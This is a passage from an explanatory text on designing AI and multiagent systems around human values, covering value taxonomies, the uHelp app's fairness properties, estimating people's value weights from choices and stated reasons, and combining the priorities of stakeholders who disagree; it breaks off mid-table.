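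Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourced moral judgements, training on human feedback, and written constitutions for AI models. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods provides enough evidence that the results are right or enough political legitimacy to impose them. Steingrüber and Baum respond that these methods put values into a system regardless of who chose them. For example, either experts or the public could write a constitution. Using one of these methods therefore doesn't by itself make a designer's choice of values legitimate, but a designer can combine any of them with a fair process.

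Steingrüber and Baum suggest that some applications may need a mixture of public participation and expert judgement. Participants could name the considerations they think relevant, and experts could veto some of these or add others. For the rental system, residents and applicants might propose criteria such as urgency of need and length of wait, while experts in housing law and ethics might veto the use of ethnicity. Residents could fairly ask who appointed the experts, and Steingrüber and Baum leave open who should make which decisions.

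## Turning a value into conditions a system can check

Suppose the designers of the rental system decide, after consulting everyone, that it should uphold equal access to housing. The landlords' software agents can't act on this value because they can't determine which decisions would serve it. Somebody has to restate it as conditions that software can test, for example that applicants with similar incomes and references get viewings equally often, whatever their ethnicity. People who agree on equal access may well disagree about that condition, since some would say that income shouldn't matter either.

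### Values, norms and design requirements

One tool for this is the values hierarchy, which the COPD workshops used in a simple form. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three levels, with values at the top. Norms, in the middle, define what it means to pursue or respect a value in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough for engineers to implement.

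IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, takes autonomy as an example. One norm under that value is not to steer users' decisions. The requirements might then be that the system always shows users the available options and the pros and cons of each.

Designers can also build a hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for. This helps someone joining a system whose designers never wrote down its values. If a rental agent asks every applicant for three years of payslips, a newcomer can ask why. The purpose may be to ensure reliable rent and, one level up, to protect the landlord's financial security.

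The guide describes the steps between levels as translations rather than deductions, so two careful teams can start from the same value and end with different requirements. Van de Poel's example is an e-health app that has to respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after some time. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees which data, and a database that records their decisions. Privacy can also mean that information goes only where people find it fitting, so that a doctor sees medical data but an employer does not. The designers would then have to establish the norms for sharing data beforehand and build them into the app.

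Van de Poel calls choosing among these meanings "conceptualisation" and turning the chosen meaning into requirements "specification". Conceptualisation is largely independent of the setting, while specification depends on it. When stakeholders object to a requirement, designers should find out whether they disagree with the chosen meaning or with how it was specified. For example, a better consent screen won't satisfy a patient who thinks privacy means secrecy, because the patient disagrees with the chosen meaning.

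### Value taxonomies

A values hierarchy doesn't record how much each branch matters, and a person may need to judge some of its requirements. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a more formal structure called a value taxonomy, defined as V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E a set of arrows between them, and I a function that assigns importance to nodes.

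Each arrow leads from a more general idea to a more specific one. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties, which are conditions that software can check against the state of the world. A property grounds the labels above it and can appear only at the end of a branch. Properties can describe outcomes or the actions themselves, for instance that an agent never lies.

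The structure is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Unlike in an ordinary tree, a node can have more than one parent. For example, "equal treatment" can be a narrower version of both "social justice" and "equality".

In Osman and d'Inverno's examples, importance runs from −1 for complete opposition, through 0 for indifference, to 1 for the utmost importance. A parent's importance has to be an aggregate of its children's, and they want the aggregation function to meet three conditions:

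- **Symmetry:** the order of the children makes no difference. Whoever draws the graph has to put one child on the left, and that choice shouldn't affect the result.
- **Idempotence:** if every child has the same importance, the parent has it too. Simple addition would fail this test, because fairness would become more important each time an engineer wrote another property under it.
- **Monotonicity:** raising the importance of a child never lowers that of the parent.

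Together, monotonicity and idempotence keep the parent's importance between those of its least and most important children. Suppose the children have importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If all three were lowered to 0.2, the parent's importance would be exactly 0.2, by idempotence. Lowering them can't raise the parent's importance, by monotonicity, so it must have been at least 0.2 before. Raising all three to 0.8 shows in the same way that it was at most 0.8.

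Several functions meet all three conditions, including the median and the maximum. Osman and d'Inverno use the simple average:

I(parent) = (sum of the children's importances) / (number of children)

Few people could put a number on every node, so software fills in the missing ones. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), a longer version of the same work, gives a procedure for this. If stakeholders rate the importance of fairness at 0.6 and one of its two children at 0.8, the other child must be 0.4. The published procedure doesn't check whether the result is within the scale, which stops at 1. If fairness is 0.9 and one child is 0.5, the other would have to be 1.3.

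If people supply numbers that don't average correctly, the procedure reports an error and stops. Osman and d'Inverno see this as a way for software to help people be more coherent. But someone can care a great deal about fairness and still give low weights to all the properties under it because they consider each one a crude measure. The procedure would report this reasonable view as an error.

### What fairness meant in two communities

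The main example in both papers is uHelp, an app for finding help within one's social network, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. Fairness emerged as an important value in design meetings with potential users. One community, single mothers from a Barcelona association of single-parent families, took fairness to mean balanced give and take because they wanted to prevent members from constantly asking for help without ever offering any.

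Osman and d'Inverno later discussed the app with a community of volunteers who support older people. Balanced give and take went against this community's values, since the community's purpose was to let older people ask for help without having to volunteer. The community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

The taxonomy for uHelp keeps both meanings. Fairness branches into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity leads to balanced give and take, which has two properties:

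- p₁: a member's requests for help are in proportion to their offers.
- p₂: a member's requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose them to help.

Fair treatment leads to a balanced division of labour, which has one property:

- p₃: tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers.

Fitting reward, another label under fair treatment, reflects the idea that some tasks are more demanding than others. It has no property yet, so software can't check it.

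Each community uses the same graph with its own weights:

| Property | Single mothers | Volunteers helping older people |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, requests against offers | 0.8 | 0 |
| p₂, requests against times chosen | 0 | 0 |
| p₃, even division of tasks | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The two meanings of fairness came from conversations with real communities, but the weights are illustrative. The single mothers' column shows an imagined later stage, after they have seen the property written for the other community and adopted it too.

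The importance of the labels above these properties depends on what the software does with the zeros. Osman and d'Inverno describe the upper nodes as inheriting the importance of the properties, and they leave branches with zero weight out of their diagrams. This suggests dropping those properties before averaging. However, the procedures in the longer paper average over all the properties first and hide the zero-weight branches afterwards. The two methods give different results:

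| Label | Zeros dropped first | All properties averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Give and take, single mothers | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Division of labour, single mothers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairness, single mothers | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Fairness, volunteers helping older people | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If the software drops the zeros, the single mothers appear to care more about give and take than about the division of labour, and less about fairness overall than the other community does. Keeping the zeros reverses both comparisons. A newcomer choosing between the two communities could get the wrong impression of either one because of how the code handles zeros.

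Dropping the zeros makes more sense here. p₁ and p₂ are alternative ways of measuring one idea, so a zero for p₂ shows only that the single mothers prefer the other measure. But always dropping zeros breaks the monotonicity condition. If the single mothers gave p₂ a weight of 0.01, give and take would have an importance of 0.405. Lowering that weight to 0 would raise the importance to 0.8.

Leaving p₂ without a weight doesn't solve the problem, because the procedure would fill the gap with the average of the other children, which is 0.8. Designers could use the maximum instead of the average, which gives "give and take" a weight of 0.8 either way, but then a single heavily weighted property would determine the importance of everything above it. A cleaner solution is to let each community mark a property as not part of what it means by the value and remove that property before averaging, so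 that a weight of zero means only indifference.

### A property that reverses its own meaning

Both papers contain a more serious slip. They explain balanced give and take in words as not asking for more help than one volunteers, but their formula for p₁ is:

requests / offers > 1

A member satisfies this only by asking for help more often than they offer it. The formula for p₂ has the same problem, and so does the formula that grades how well a member satisfies p₁, because the grade rises with the ratio. If designers set the highest possible ratio at 5, a member who asked 10 times and offered twice gets the top grade of 1, while one who asked twice and offered 10 times gets −0.8. An app that used these formulas would favour the members whom the single mothers wanted to restrain.

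The ratio should be the other way up:

offers / requests ≥ 1

The "≥" sign includes members who ask exactly as often as they offer. In code, checking that offers ≥ requests would be safer, because it avoids dividing by zero when a member has made no requests.

The slip is easy to overlook because the label and the verbal description are both right. The worked example in the papers doesn't expose it either, since it assumes grades for the properties instead of calculating them from members' records. A few invented members would have been enough:

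| Member's record | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Asked 10 times, offered 2 | Satisfied | Violated |
| Asked 2 times, offered 10 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Asked 3 times, offered 3 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Joined this week, asked once, offered 0 | Undefined | Violated |
| Asked once, offered 40 | Violated | Satisfied |

Any of the single mothers could have spotted the mistake in the first row without knowing how to read a formula. This is a good reason for stakeholders to test properties on cases before engineers build them into a system.

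The last two rows show that the corrected formula needs discussion too. A mother who joins the app because of an emergency would violate it with her first request, so the community might want to give new members some time before the rule applies. The member with 40 offers satisfies it, although her give and take is hardly balanced. If engineers also inverted the ratio in the grading formula, the member with 40 offers would get a high grade, and the member who asked and offered three times would get 0. The community may be happy with that, since its complaint was about people who take too much, but it may also worry about members who exhaust themselves. The phrase "balanced give and take" doesn't specify whether giving far more than one takes is acceptable.

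Cases can also help a community choose between properties. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp starts with p₂, which counts how often others chose a member to help. Some members volunteer repeatedly but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The designers then add p₁, which counts offers. This is fairer to those members, but someone could now earn credit without helping, by volunteering only for tasks they expect to go to someone else.

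Van de Poel recommends testing prototypes to see whether a design realises its intended values when people use it properly, and how well it holds up when they don't. Invented cases can't replace such tests, because designers won't think of everything that real members do. They are much cheaper, though, and stakeholders can discuss them before any software exists.

### Who writes the properties

In Osman and d'Inverno's approach, stakeholders discuss and agree on the abstract values, and engineers define the properties that ground them, because few stakeholders have the time, willingness or ability to write formal conditions. This means engineers make decisions that look technical but are partly moral.

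The property for an even division of work shows how this happens. Its formula is:

difference(D, U) < ε

Here D is the actual distribution of tasks among volunteers, U is a perfectly even one, and ε is a threshold that somebody has to choose. One of the measures of difference that Osman and d'Inverno suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose three volunteers share 12 tasks:

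| Tasks per volunteer | Divergence from an even split | Fair if ε = 0.1? | Fair if ε = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 6, 4, 2 | 0.09 | Yes | No |
| 10, 1, 1 | 0.53 | No | No |

With ε at 0.1, the app would let one volunteer do three times as many tasks as another. The volunteers might find that unfair, but they are unlikely to object to "ε = 0.1" in a specification. They could give an opinion on the split of 6, 4 and 2 tasks. They might also point out that the formula counts a five-minute errand and an afternoon at the hospital as one task each.

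In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026) criticise this kind of handover. They note that even in value sensitive design, which emphasises stakeholder involvement, designers usually mediate how values are interpreted. They want stakeholders to define what a value means in context, and they want each value to be traceable through design decisions and system components to observable results. With such a record, a volunteer who complained about her workload could find out which property the app had checked and who had set the threshold. Herrmann and colleagues derive these requirements from the weaknesses of existing approaches and have not yet tried them in a real system.

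Osman and d'Inverno suggest that software could learn parts of a taxonomy from people's past interactions and then ask them to approve or correct the result. This would be less work for stakeholders than writing formal properties themselves. However, their approval is a meaningful check only if they understand what a formula does, so they would also need to see the results it gives in particular cases.

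### Work with doctors and firefighters

A project at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona has doctors judge cases from the start. The hospital works with four established principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing harm), autonomy and justice. In discussions with Osman and d'Inverno, three doctors agreed that justice comes first at their hospital, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. The discussions also produced three other values, which were cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

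These conversations show that some professionals can rank abstract values without much difficulty, but they don't show what the values mean in practice. In a later study of that question, described in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025), the team is compiling patient cases, each with the patient's condition, a medical action and the change in condition afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of the four principles. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best match the doctors' judgements.

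The method suits values for which there are many plausible formulas. Osman mentions income inequality, which economists measure with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others. For beneficence, the researchers ask a doctor whether a particular patient was better off, which doctors are trained to judge, rather than which formula to use.

Several formulas may fit the doctors' judgements equally well but give different results for a new patient, particularly if the cases are few or similar to each other. The formulas also depend on whose judgements are used. Doctors are well placed to judge whether a treatment caused harm, but patients may have a different view of whether it respected their autonomy, and the study as Osman describes it collects only the doctors' judgements.

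The researchers have also worked with firefighters, whose departments supply their own lists of values. Osman and d'Inverno report that the values of firefighters in Costa Rica differed categorically from those in Catalonia, so a taxonomy built for one department could mislead another. Osman describes plans to use simulations to train recruits, who arrive with their own value systems. Practising decisions in a simulation could bring their values closer to their department's. Unusually, the newcomers here would adapt to the system's values. As of the 2025 paper, Osman had reported no results from either the hospital study or the firefighter training.

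### When values change

A property can become outdated even after everyone has tested and approved it. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of the internet, whose designers built it to store information forever, although many people would now like it to forget sensitive information about them. In *Design for value change*, Van de Poel (2018) observed that value sensitive design had paid little attention to such changes.

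In the 2024 chapter, Van de Poel distinguishes five types of change. A new value may emerge or become more prominent, as sustainability did in the second half of the twentieth century. An existing value may become relevant to a technology, often because the technology has unexpected effects. The relative importance of values may shift. People may come to understand a value differently. When Google introduced its Glass headset, people felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so designers had to consider physical space as well as information. Finally, the requirements may change while the value stays the same, as when a vessel made of plastic has to meet different safety requirements from one made of steel.

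A value taxonomy can accommodate all five. Designers add a label for a new value or a new understanding of an old one, add a property for a new requirement, and adjust the weights when priorities shift. In uHelp, the general taxonomy gained a new branch when the volunteers helping older people joined, and each community could then set its own weights. The single mothers kept their definition and could borrow from the new one.

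However, someone still has to notice when values change. If the single mothers gradually stopped minding who asked for help, uHelp would keep checking p₁ and reporting violations. Van de Poel therefore calls for continued monitoring after launch, and Herrmann and colleagues want stakeholders to be able to revise what a value means while the system is in use. A community also needs a rule for who may approve a revision. Otherwise, members who ask for a lot of help could campaign to set the weight of p₁ to zero, and it would be hard to tell whether the community's values had changed or those members were trying to escape a rule.

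Separate weights are also hard to apply when communities overlap. Suppose a single mother also volunteers to help older people, and she asks a fellow volunteer to look after her children. The app should compare her requests with her offers under one set of weights and ignore them under the other. Osman and d'Inverno define a context by the conditions that hold in it, so software could detect which community's weights apply. They don't work out what should happen when the conditions for two contexts hold at once.

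## Estimating how much each value matters to each person

The weights in the uHelp example were illustrative. In a real system, they have to come from value system estimation. Designers can ask people about their values in a questionnaire, observe what they choose, or read the reasons they give for their choices, but these sources often give different estimates.

### Four friends and two ways to travel

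*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes four friends choosing between a private car and a shared one. The friends agree that power, tradition and safety matter. Each friend gives every value a weight and rates how well each option serves it, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). An option's score is again the weighted sum of its ratings. The table lists weights and ratings in the order power, tradition, safety.

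| Friend | Weights | Ratings, private car | Ratings, car sharing | Score, private car | Score, car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The ratings show what a friend takes each value to mean for these two options, and the weights show how much the value matters to them. Friend 2 gives the private car a 6 for power because people who share a car can't always choose where to go. He thinks he drives badly, so he considers sharing safer. His score for the private car is 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6, compared with 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4 for car sharing.

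Friends 2 and 3 both choose car sharing, but friend 2 cares most about safety and friend 3 about power. Their choices alone don't reveal this difference. An observer who also knew all of friend 2's ratings could infer only that his weight for power is below one third, since a higher weight would have made him choose the private car. Friend 3 would choose car sharing whatever her weights were, because she rates it at least as highly as the private car on every value. The same is true of friend 4, and friend 1 would choose the private car whatever the weights.

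### What each kind of evidence can show

A questionnaire can cover every value on a list, including those that a person's recent choices never tested. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) mention the common criticisms that such lists are incomplete and ignore context.

People make choices in a particular context, and those choices can show what they will give up. But people can make the same choice for different reasons, as friends 2 and 3 do, or by mistake. A driver who takes a slow route may like the scenery or may have misread the map. Siebert and colleagues cite an argument that an observer can't infer both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it from behaviour alone, and so has to assume something about one to infer the other.

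Written reasons can distinguish between these explanations, since the driver could mention the scenery. But people may leave out what seems obvious to them or give the reason that sounds most respectable.

### Choices and reasons in an energy consultation

Siebert and colleagues compared participants' choices with the reasons they gave in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, which Liscio's team had also used to test Axies. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options, including letting the municipality take the lead, leaving the matter to residents or to the market, and investing in energy storage. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports that 876 of them also gave reasons, in 3,229 texts. Four annotators found 18 values in the texts,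 and the researchers used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

To estimate each participant's priorities from their choices, the researchers first made a table of which values were relevant to which options. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 texts about that option mentioned it. A participant's score for each value was then the sum of the points they had given to the options it was relevant to.

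This method barely distinguished between participants. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it received 100 points and ranked first or tied for first for everyone. All five values were relevant to the two most popular options, so anyone who divided their points between those two had all five values tied.

Estimating priorities from reasons was simpler. The researchers counted how often each participant's texts mentioned each value.

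They also combined the two sources, giving priority to the reasons when they conflicted. They based this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. The combined method has three steps:

1. If someone gives leadership as a reason for one option and self-determination for another, assume that each value mattered only for the option where they mentioned it.
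2. If the ranking based on choices puts another value above the one they mentioned, assume that the higher-ranked value was not relevant to that option for this person, and recalculate the ranking.
3. If two values are still tied and the person mentioned only one of them, put that one first.

Suppose a participant gives 60 points to the municipality and 40 to storage. Her only explanation is that somebody has to take charge of the energy transition, which annotators label as leadership. Based on her choices, leadership and cooperation get 60 points each, and the other three values get 100 each. Step 2 removes those three from the municipality option, leaving them with 40 points each. Step 3 puts leadership ahead of cooperation.

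Leadership now ranks first, as her explanation suggests it should. But cooperation ranks second, ahead of cost-effectiveness, although she mentioned neither. The method can therefore rank one value above another without evidence.

To test the estimates, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They made 1,047 comparisons and couldn't tell in 281 of them. Both evaluators judged the same pair for the same person 269 times but agreed only 122 times (45%). Siebert and colleagues reported that, in those 122 cases, the combined method matched the evaluators 3.31 times as often as the method based on choices. In the extended version, the figure is 2.64.

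Both figures exaggerate the advantage of combining the sources. The choice-based method was easy to beat, and the researchers selected pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. Using the reasons alone did almost as well as combining them with the choices. The evaluators had read the same reasons, and nobody asked the participants whether the estimates were right.

The municipality would have got very different pictures of its residents from their choices and from their stated reasons. On average, leadership came last or joint last when the researchers used choices, and first when they used reasons. Which ranking to believe depends partly on whether people's stated reasons are what motivated them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices rest on intuition rather than deliberation. Liscio and colleagues respond that they are trying to support public participation, which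 involves deliberating, rather than to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a good defence in a consultation, where people expect to justify their views, but it is less convincing for a software agent that has to predict what its user would want.

When choices and reasons conflict, the software could ask the person which is right. Few participants have time for many questions, so Liscio and colleagues tested a strategy of starting with those whose choices and reasons conflicted most. They used existing annotations as the answers and trained a language model on them to label the remaining texts. The strategy was no better than picking participants at random. It tended to select people who had written very little. A ranking based on one or two reasons is mostly ties, so it differs greatly from a ranking based on choices, and the apparent conflict may often have come from a lack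 of information.

### Learning from comparisons

Even an accurate ranking doesn't show how much more one value matters than another, which an agent needs to know to make trade-offs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn this by showing people two courses of action, such as two train routes, and asking which they prefer overall. They also ask which better serves each value, such as comfort.

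An algorithm uses the answers to learn a scoring function for each value and a set of weights for each group of people with similar priorities. Each scoring function is a shared grounding that gives any option a score for one value, such as comfort. A group's weights combine these scores into an overall score.

To learn scores from comparisons, the researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that people favour option x over option y:

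P(x over y) = exp(A(x)) / (exp(A(x)) + exp(A(y)))

Here A(x) is the score of option x. If x scores 2 and y scores 1, the probability that a person prefers x to y is about 0.73. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. During training, the algorithm adjusts the scores so that the options people favoured become more probable.

The algorithm finds the groups by repeating two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences, then adjusts the weights and scoring functions to fit the new groups better. Occasional random changes help it avoid settling on a poor solution. The algorithm gives priority to matching what people said about each value, because otherwise it could predict choices better by changing what "comfort" means, which would make the weight on comfort hard to interpret.

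### Four measures of fit

The researchers evaluate the result with four measures. **Discordance** is the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. The other three are based on it:

- **Coherence** shows how well the shared meaning of a value matches people's own judgements about that value. It is 1 minus the average discordance between the two. For a set of values, it is the average over the values.
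- **Representativeness** shows how well the groups' value systems match their members' overall preferences. It is 1 minus the average discordance between each person and their group.
- **Conciseness** shows whether the groups really differ. It is the smallest discordance between any two groups' value systems.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each compare the same ten pairs of train routes. The algorithm puts Ana and Ben in group 1 and Carla in group 2.

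| Comparison | Pairs ordered differently, out of ten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning of comfort against the judgements of Ana, Ben and Carla | 0, 1 and 2 | Coherence for comfort = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Each group's value system against the preferences of Ana, Ben and Carla | 1, 2 and 3 | Representativeness = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Group 1's value system against group 2's | 4 | Conciseness = 0.4 |

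More groups usually improve representativeness, since each can fit its members more closely. But if a third group ordered only one pair differently from group 1, conciseness would fall to 0.1. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* therefore looks for the solution with the highest ratio of conciseness to (1 − representativeness). In the two-group example, this ratio is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

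An average can be high even when the result fits some people badly. If nine people agree completely with the shared meaning of a value and the tenth disagrees on half the pairs, coherence is still 0.95.

### Results with real and simulated people

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* tested an early version of the method on real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers. Each traveller had made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

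Nobody had asked the travellers which route better served each value, so the researchers inferred the answers from the routes' features. They counted the faster route as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and the one with fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. In the 28% of cases where neither route had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, the algorithm could rank either one as more comfortable. Coherence reached a perfect 1.0, but this shows only that the algorithm reproduced the researchers' definitions, and the travellers may have understood comfort differently.

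With a single group, the learned value system matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect the algorithm exploited the cases where it was free to define comfort. With three groups, the figure rose to 84.5%. About 262 travellers were in a group that gave comfort most of the weight, 88 in one that favoured time, and 38 in one that favoured cost.

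Trip purpose, which the algorithm had no information about, provides some independent support for these groups. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample.

The number of groups was partly a human decision. Two groups gave the best ratio of conciseness to (1 − representativeness) but matched only 81.5% of choices, barely more than one group did. The researchers chose three because the improvement was more noticeable.

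The later version of the method, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, handles sequences of actions and keeps collecting comparisons while software agents learn to act on each group's values. The researchers tested it only with simulated people, in two simple environments. In the first, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In the second, a car has to reach its destination while respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads.

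| | Swiss trains | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 388, real | 15, simulated | 28, simulated |
| Actual number of value systems | Unknown | 5 | 14 |
| Groups | 3 | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Coherence | 1.0, with constructed answers | 0.95–0.97 | 0.75–0.89 |
| Conciseness | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The figures for the simulated people come from comparisons that the researchers set aside for testing. An earlier algorithm that asked no further questions during learning reached a representativeness of 0.92 for the firefighters and 0.77 for the car. Follow-up questions therefore seem useful, especially in the harder environment. The low conciseness means that at least two of the groups usually had nearly the same preferences, and in some runs two groups with different weights behaved identically.

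Simulated people can also answer far more questions than real people would. Each simulated firefighter made 100 overall comparisons and 100 for each of the two values before any follow-up questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the method will have to work with fewer questions in real use.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong weights

An algorithm can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about their values. In separate work on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, giving each driver weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver's weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the algorithm learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 from that driver's routes.

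The learned weights produced the same routes as the true ones, and they correctly predicted the driver's preferences between other routes 95% of the time. Yet they give the impression that the driver cares about sustainability. Fast roads in this network also tended to use less fuel, so the algorithm couldn't distinguish a preference for speed from a preference for sustainability. In the team's firefighter simulation, where the two values conflicted more clearly, the learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

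Whether incorrect weights matter depends on how designers use them. A navigation agent that stays on the same roads could work well with the wrong weights. But if the city introduced a slower route with much lower emissions, the agent might choose it for a driver who only wanted to arrive quickly. To prevent this, designers can ask people to compare options that bring the values into conflict, even if such options are rare in everyday life.

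Weights also depend on the units of the scores. In another example from the same work, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The motorway has the better weighted total, −5.4 against −5.6. If we measured efficiency in units half as large, its scores would double and, with the same weights, the city route would have the better total, −9.2 against −9.6. A newcomer therefore can't compare their own weights with a system's unless both use the same scales.

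### Do people mean the same thing by a value?

The four friends don't have the near-consensus on meanings that the method assumes. Friend 2 thinks a private car gives him more power, but friend 3 thinks car sharing gives her more. If an algorithm applied friend 2's ratings to everyone, it would predict that friend 3 would choose the private car, with a score of 4.5 against 3.5 for car sharing. When she chose car sharing, it would estimate her weight for power at below one third, although her true weight is 0.5 and power is the value she cares about most.

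Asking about each value separately can reveal this disagreement. If friends 2 and 3 each said which option gave them more power, no shared scoring function could match both answers, so coherence would fall. The Swiss study couldn't detect such disagreements because the researchers had constructed the answers. The simulations couldn't test the assumption either, because the researchers gave all the simulated people in each environment the same underlying meanings.

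Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. It would also fail for fairness in the two uHelp communities. Designers could learn a separate meaning for each community, but they would need more answers from each and could no longer directly compare the communities' weights.

### Can one value always make up for another?

Adding up weighted scores also implies that no value is absolute. This is realistic for many decisions. The driver above, for example, cares more about efficiency than sustainability but sensibly accepts a slightly longer trip to save a lot of fuel.

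A weighted sum doesn't work for someone who insists on a minimum. Suppose a traveller rates options from 1 to 7 for safety and convenience. She refuses anything below 4 for safety, and above that cares mostly about convenience. She would choose an option with 4 for safety and 1 for convenience over one with 3 for safety and 7 for convenience, which requires a safety weight above 6/7. She would also choose 4 for safety and 7 for convenience over 7 for safety and 1 for convenience, which requires a safety weight below 2/3. No single weight satisfies both conditions, so an algorithm that learned a weight from her choices would get some of them wrong.

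The method also excludes negative weights, so, unlike Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies, it can't represent someone who actively opposes a value.

The Swiss data suggest that simple weights miss part of what drives people's choices. A neural network that ignored values and treated the travellers as one person matched about 96% of their choices, compared with 84.5% for the three groups. The study describes no separate test set, so the network may partly have memorised the data. Still, the researchers concluded that the travellers' preferences were too complex for a weighted sum of a few easily understood values. They accepted the weighted sum's lower accuracy because nobody could read a person's priorities from the network.

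Designers could compromise by letting the weights depend on the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. For the traveller who insists on a minimum, designers could add a norm that rules out any option scoring below 4 for safety, and apply her weights only to the rest.

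## Combining the priorities of stakeholders who disagree

An agent that plans trips for one traveller can use that traveller's weights. But if the four friends choosing between a private car and a shared one have to travel together, they need a single decision. Somebody then has to combine their value systems or find another way to decide.

### Disagreement over meaning and over importance

Friends 2 and 3 disagree about how much safety matters, and also about what power means in this choice.

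Averaging the weights is a reasonable compromise, but averaging opposed meanings can cancel them out. On power, the friends rate the private car 7, 6, 2 and 1, and car sharing 1, 2, 6 and 7. Both options average 4, so power would have a weight of 0.35 in the combined value system without favouring either option, although every friend thinks it clearly favours one.

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, describe two people who both put security first. One wants widespread gun ownership so that people can defend themselves, and the other wants strict gun control. A combined value system would still rank security first, but would define it in a way neither accepts. Abia and colleagues recommend combining personal meanings only when they differ slightly, and otherwise asking everyone to use a shared definition.

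They also suggest two compromises. Designers could leave out any value that stakeholders define too differently, though this might remove the value people care about most. Designers could instead split the value, for example into public security and private security, and ask everyone to weight both. Splitting keeps more information, but it means going back to value identification.

Stakeholders can agree on the name of a value but disagree about what it means, as in the dispute over the polluting factory. *The Role of Values* (Pigmans, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of water safety, which nobody involved in flood policy is likely to oppose. One stakeholder may take it to mean not building on riverbanks, while another may think of flood defences or quick recovery after a flood.

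### The value system closest to everyone's

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system at the smallest total distance from everyone's. Their method combines people's ratings of the options first and their priorities afterwards. For a single rating, it finds the number c that minimises:

D(c) = (Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is person i's rating, wᵢ is that person's influence, and p is a number of at least 1 that determines how heavily large disagreements count. One gap of 4 points counts as much as four gaps of 1 point when p is 1, and as much as sixteen when p is 2. As p approaches infinity, only the largest gap matters.

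Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it does the best it can for whoever is furthest from the result. The friends' safety ratings for the private car, which are 7, 3, 3 and 1, show the difference:

| p | Combined rating | Total distance from the friends | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
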